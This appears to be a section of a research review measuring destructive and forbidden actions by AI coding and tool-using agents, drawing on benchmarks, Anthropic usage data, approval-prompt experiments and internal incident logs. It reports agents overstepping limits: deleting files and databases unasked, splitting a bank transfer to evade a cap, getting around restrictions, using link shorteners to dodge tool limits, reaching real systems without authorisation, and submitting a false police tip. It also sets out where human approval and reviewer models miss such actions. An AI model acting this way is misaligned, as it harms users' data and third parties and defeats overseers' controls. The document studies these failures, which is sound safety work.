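Changing an agent's tools can also reduce mistakes without the agent having to ask a person anything. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built about 7,400 routine tasks from real projects, such as completing a function, moving code to another file or deleting a file. They gave two open-source agents purpose-built tools and guidelines on common mistakes. Misbehaviour fell by 52% for smolagents and by 32% for OpenHands. These figures count broken syntax and failure to read the right files as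 misbehaviour, so they don't measure the change in destructive actions alone.

The study also measured how often agents deleted files without being asked during routine work. In file management tasks, smolagents and OpenHands did so in 8% to 24% of cases. In tasks that asked only for code, the agents did so in at most 0.5% of cases, whatever the model, although they were able to delete files in those tasks too.

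### How much does the model matter?

The experiments seem to give conflicting results on how much the choice of model matters. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, swapping the model inside Claude Code changed the overeager rate by up to 15.9 percentage points, from 11.8% to 27.7%. Wang and colleagues report that differences between models explain only 2% of the variance in harm, while differences between replications explain 75%.

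Most of the disagreement comes from comparing percentage points with shares of variance. The five models in Wang and colleagues' study caused harm in 18%, 19%, 25%, 31% and 33% of sessions, a spread of 15 points, which is almost the same as in Claude Code. But harm in individual replications was close to all or nothing. In 51 of them no model caused harm, and in 18 every model did. If outcomes are all or nothing and a quarter are harmful, their variance is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. The variance of the five models' rates is about 0.0037, or 2% of that.

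The choice of model can therefore nearly double the average risk and still explain very little of the variance, because situations differ much more than models do. The 15 points are the relevant figure for choosing a model. When a particular session goes wrong, the shared database is the first place to look for the cause, though the model can still determine the outcome in a single situation, as the Replit case shows.

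Newer models may also cause less harm. Wang and colleagues later tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 63 of the replications, and it caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models on the same cases. But in tests by Hu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm more often than the older DeepSeek-V3 (79.6% versus 72.4%). The newer version got stuck less often, which the researchers suspect gave it more opportunities to do damage.

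Qu and colleagues attribute 56% of the variation in average rates across 20 pairs of product and model to the product, 21% to the model and 23% to particular combinations of the two. Averaging removes the differences between scenarios, so these shares don't measure how much the scenario matters. The pairs also did not face exactly the same tests, because the software steered each pair towards its own weaknesses.

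Studies disagree about how much the software around the model matters. Hu and colleagues ran 100 of their tasks in three different agent loops and found similar average rates of harm, at 70.5%, 67.8% and 68.0%. The ranking of the models also stayed much the same. This fits the ten cases above, in which the commercial products did about as well as the homemade loop. However, the two overeager benchmarks found huge differences between products. The most likely explanation is that the three loops differ mainly in how they pass messages back and forth, while finished products also differ in their instructions, their tools and when they ask the user. Nobody has yet changed these one at a time in the same product.

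### The same task as text and as action

An experiment on execution rights would give one model the same task twice, once allowing it only to suggest an action and once allowing it to carry the action out. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) comes closest, using a simulated bank. The bank's rules forbid both transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. The paper tests two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, on identical requests with and without a transfer tool.

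Without the tool, Llama never proposed breaking the rules, but with it, the model made or attempted a forbidden transfer in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed. In one example, a user wanted to move $2,000 as an internal correction. Llama refused as a chatbot, citing the limit, but as an agent it sent $1,000 twice. Mistral was less consistent, and when requests were framed as emergencies, it broke the rules in 18% of cases both with and without the tool.

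Here, having the tool seems to have changed how often the model made the error. If this held for coding, the worked example would need a correction, since it assumes the same number of errors with and without execution rights.

One reason for caution is that a chatbot has no means of transferring money, so it may be stating the obvious when it says it cannot. Another is that the two versions with tools, one that blocked forbidden transfers and one that let them through, must have differed in some other way too. Yu and colleagues say the model saw the same information in both and ran without randomness, so its first transfer should have been the same. In the published example, though, it tried to send $2,000 in one version and $1,000 in the other.

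*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Of the requests that five open models refused in chat, between 10% and 52% led to an unsafe tool call when the models had tools. In Cartagena and Teixeira's *Mind the GAP* (2026), six models sometimes refused a request in words but carried out the forbidden action through a tool call in the same reply. This happened 219 times even when the instructions stressed safety.

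The figures from Gupta and colleagues count only requests that a model refused in chat but answered with an unsafe call when it had tools. Overall, three of the five models made unsafe calls for a smaller share of requests than they had failed to refuse in chat. Command R 7B, for example, did not refuse 33% of the requests in chat but made unsafe calls for only 11%, mainly because it rarely used its tools. The wording of the requests also differed, since the versions with tools specified which tool to use. Helping with a harmful request is also a different kind of error from wiping the wrong database while trying to help.

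No published experiment appears to have compared one model on the same coding task when it could only suggest code and when it could also execute commands. Such an experiment could start from the replications. In one group, programmers could work on the Replit case with an agent that needs their approval for every command, while in a second group the same agent works alone. The agent would see the same results in both groups, so only the right to execute would differ. Half of the sessions in each group would use the matched control. The researchers would also have to log every dangerous command that a programmer refused.

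## How often deployed agents take risky actions and what users approve

Incident catalogues leave out uneventful sessions, but companies that run coding agents can count them. Anthropic has published more detailed figures from its session records than most such companies, along with tests of how well people and models screen dangerous commands. It also sells the agent it measures, and a model assigned many of the labels.

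### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, the service other companies use to build products on its models. Claude read each call along with the standing instructions and the conversation so far, then judged how risky the action was, how independently the agent was working, whether a person was involved and whether the action was reversible. Anthropic's researchers could validate these judgments only against internal data, because privacy limits kept them from reading customers' conversations.

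Only 0.8% of the calls looked irreversible. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval, and 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. The 73% is an upper bound because Anthropic's manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported a person where there was none, though it was nearly always right when it reported nobody.

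The 0.8% is the share of actions that are irreversible, not the share that destroy data. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for about half of the calls, so the figure for coding agents alone could be higher or lower. The sample also includes an unknown number of tests and simulations.

The label may also miss many wrong-target errors, because Claude could only classify an action by what it appeared to do. For example, it could easily label "make test" in the demo project with the shared database as reversible.

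Because irreversible calls are so rare, small labelling errors can greatly distort their estimated share. If Claude wrongly marked one in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, the true share would be about 0.3%. If it missed half of the irreversible calls and made no other mistakes, the true share would be 1.6%.

### From irreversible actions to harmful ones

Even a share of 0.8% adds up to many actions. Suppose agents make ten million tool calls a day, an invented figure, and Anthropic's share applies to them:

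10,000,000 × 0.008 = 80,000 irreversible actions a day

If people are involved in these as often as in other actions, at least 27% of them, or 21,600, happen without anyone involved. The number that do harm depends on e, the share of irreversible actions that are harmful mistakes:

harmful actions a day = 80,000 × e

Agents do harm 80 times a day if e is one in 1,000, but less than once a day if it is one in 100,000. Anthropic's study does not measure e. Most irreversible actions are presumably what the user wanted, as when an agent sends an email it was told to send.

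The risk per session is also higher than the risk per call. If calls were independent, a session with 50 calls would have a 33% chance of including at least one irreversible action. In practice, an agent that answers customers' emails may take such actions all day, while one that edits a program may never take any. Anthropic could not calculate the actual rate per session because it has no reliable way to link separate API calls into sessions.

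Laboratory tests can't supply e either. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the system card for Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, gives a destructive rate of 18% to 25% for that model in Claude Code settings, compared with 40% to 48% for Claude Opus 4.6. These tests used prefill, meaning the testers wrote the beginning of the model's output. In Anthropic's automated monitoring, fewer than one output in 10,000 circumvented a restriction. The two figures count different behaviours, but much of the gap is probably because the tests put the model in situations that could easily lead to destructive actions, while most real outputs don't occur in such situations.

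### How users loosen control

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code. When it studied them, the tool asked before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

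Automatic approval may have risen partly because the experienced users were heavy users who were more willing to trust the agent from the start. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before it came out in February averaged about five a day.

Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when needed. It argues that requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. This argument is reasonable for file edits, which a user can inspect and undo, but interrupting an agent offers much less protection against a deletion. The disk at PocketOS was deleted in nine seconds, while a typical turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. People also interrupt mostly for reasons other than preventing damage. They most often did so to supply missing context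 or corrections (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

Users had loosened the controls in other ways by the summer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In June, about half of the command-line version's active users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered any Python or JavaScript program. Such rules permit almost anything, because these programs can delete files or connect to a database.

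### What an approval is worth

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same post. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, puts the figure at 93%. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users approve prompts without reading them.

The 97% approval rate alone can't show whether users read the prompts. If nearly all the commands are safe and useful, a careful user will approve nearly all of them. A user who reads every prompt and one who refuses three in 100 at random could both end up at 97%. Anthropic contrasts this rate with the plans that Claude proposes before starting work, of which users reject 39%. But people reject plans for many reasons, including a preference for another approach, and they rarely have such a preference about routine commands like listing the files in a folder.

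To test whether people refuse dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The command never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

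Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length. Auto mode alone would have stopped 937 of the commands. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so using both checks would have stopped 943.

A developer whose customers' records were at stake might read more carefully than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake. But the planted command was plainly dangerous, whereas a command with the wrong database address can look like the expected next step. Real users could therefore do better or worse than 13.6%. In Wang and colleagues' safeguard tests, no session with the simulated user ended in harm, and real users are very unlikely to match that.

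If 86.4% of dangerous commands get past approval prompts in daily use too, turning the prompts off would increase the harm from those commands by only about 16%. Replacing the prompts with auto mode would cut the harm to about an eighth, because only 11% of the commands would get through.

Approving a command is harder than accepting a line of code. A code suggestion appears next to the code it has to work with, and the developer can ignore it or delete it later.

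An approval prompt may show only a short command, and the agent waits until the user answers. Anthropic writes that developers face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. Users therefore have less information and more reason to hurry than when they review a code suggestion, even though an approved command runs at once and a mistake is harder to undo. Prompts for file edits are more like code suggestions, because the user can see and reverse the change.

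Pasting a command from a chat window is somewhere in between. The command also takes effect immediately, but the developer has to choose a terminal and run it there, which may make them look at it again. In the worked example, such a developer was assumed to overlook a destructive mistake 5% of the time. The testers' 86.4% can't simply replace that figure, because clicking "allow" takes less thought.

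### Models that approve actions

Anthropic tested auto mode on actions from its own employees' sessions before making it the default. Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and wrongly allowed about nine of 52 real overeager actions (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

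The reviewing model works in two stages. The first is fast, outputs only yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model reviews it again, with reasoning, before deciding. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of the ordinary ones. Anthropic added the second stage to cut these false alarms to about one-twentieth, accepting that it would miss more overeager actions.

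In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For instance, a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request, and the model treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

The share of blocks that are correct depends on how rare overeager actions are. Suppose ten of every 10,000 reviewed actions are overeager. With the error rates above, the model would stop about eight of them and let two through, but it would also block about 40 harmless actions, so roughly five in six blocks would be mistakes. This is tolerable because the agent usually needs only one retry after a mistaken block, but the number of blocked actions is a poor measure of how many disasters the model prevented.

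Cursor has a similar reviewer. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. They do not say how many of the blocked actions were dangerous or how many dangerous ones got through. Most actions never reach the reviewer because a sandbox or a list of permitted commands already covers them. Anthropic's 0.4% counts only mistaken blocks, so it can't be compared with Cursor's 4%.

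Anthropic also compared approval methods in real use by having a model grade harm from 0 to 10 in sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share data, and Anthropic's safety system had flagged all of them. A 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

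These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session. If the safety system flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would be the same in both modes. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic still advises them to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Those who do have more opportunity to cause serious harm, whoever approves the commands. The result agrees with the experiment on paid testers, which is stronger evidence because both reviewers judged the same commands.

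### Companies reading their own logs

Anthropic keeps an internal record of its agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. When a user told an agent to cancel "my job", it picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Another agent tried to change the structure of a production database. These mistakes resemble the wrong-target errors in public reports, but outsiders would probably not have heard of them if Anthropic had not published them.

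Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes more cases. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade a tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judges that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

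The form case shows that how serious an agent's action seems depends on who judges it. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia while inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families, but the tip might rank very low on a scale built around deleted data and leaked code. A model that could only suggest text would have written the same false tip without sending it to anyone.

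The choice of categories affects all of these figures. Anthropic decides what counts as irreversible, which sessions its safety system flags and how severe a deletion is. Cursor counts blocked actions and interrupted chats, while Anthropic counts tool calls, sessions or model outputs depending on the figure, so nobody can add the companies' figures together or use them to rank the products. Each company also sees only how its own products are used. Its logs may record the command that deleted a database but not whether the owner had a backup, or whether the agent's work was reviewed elsewhere.

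Even a company with full access to its records can miss incidents. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. In August, while gathering material for an outside investigation by METR, it found relevant transcripts that the search had left out, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these.
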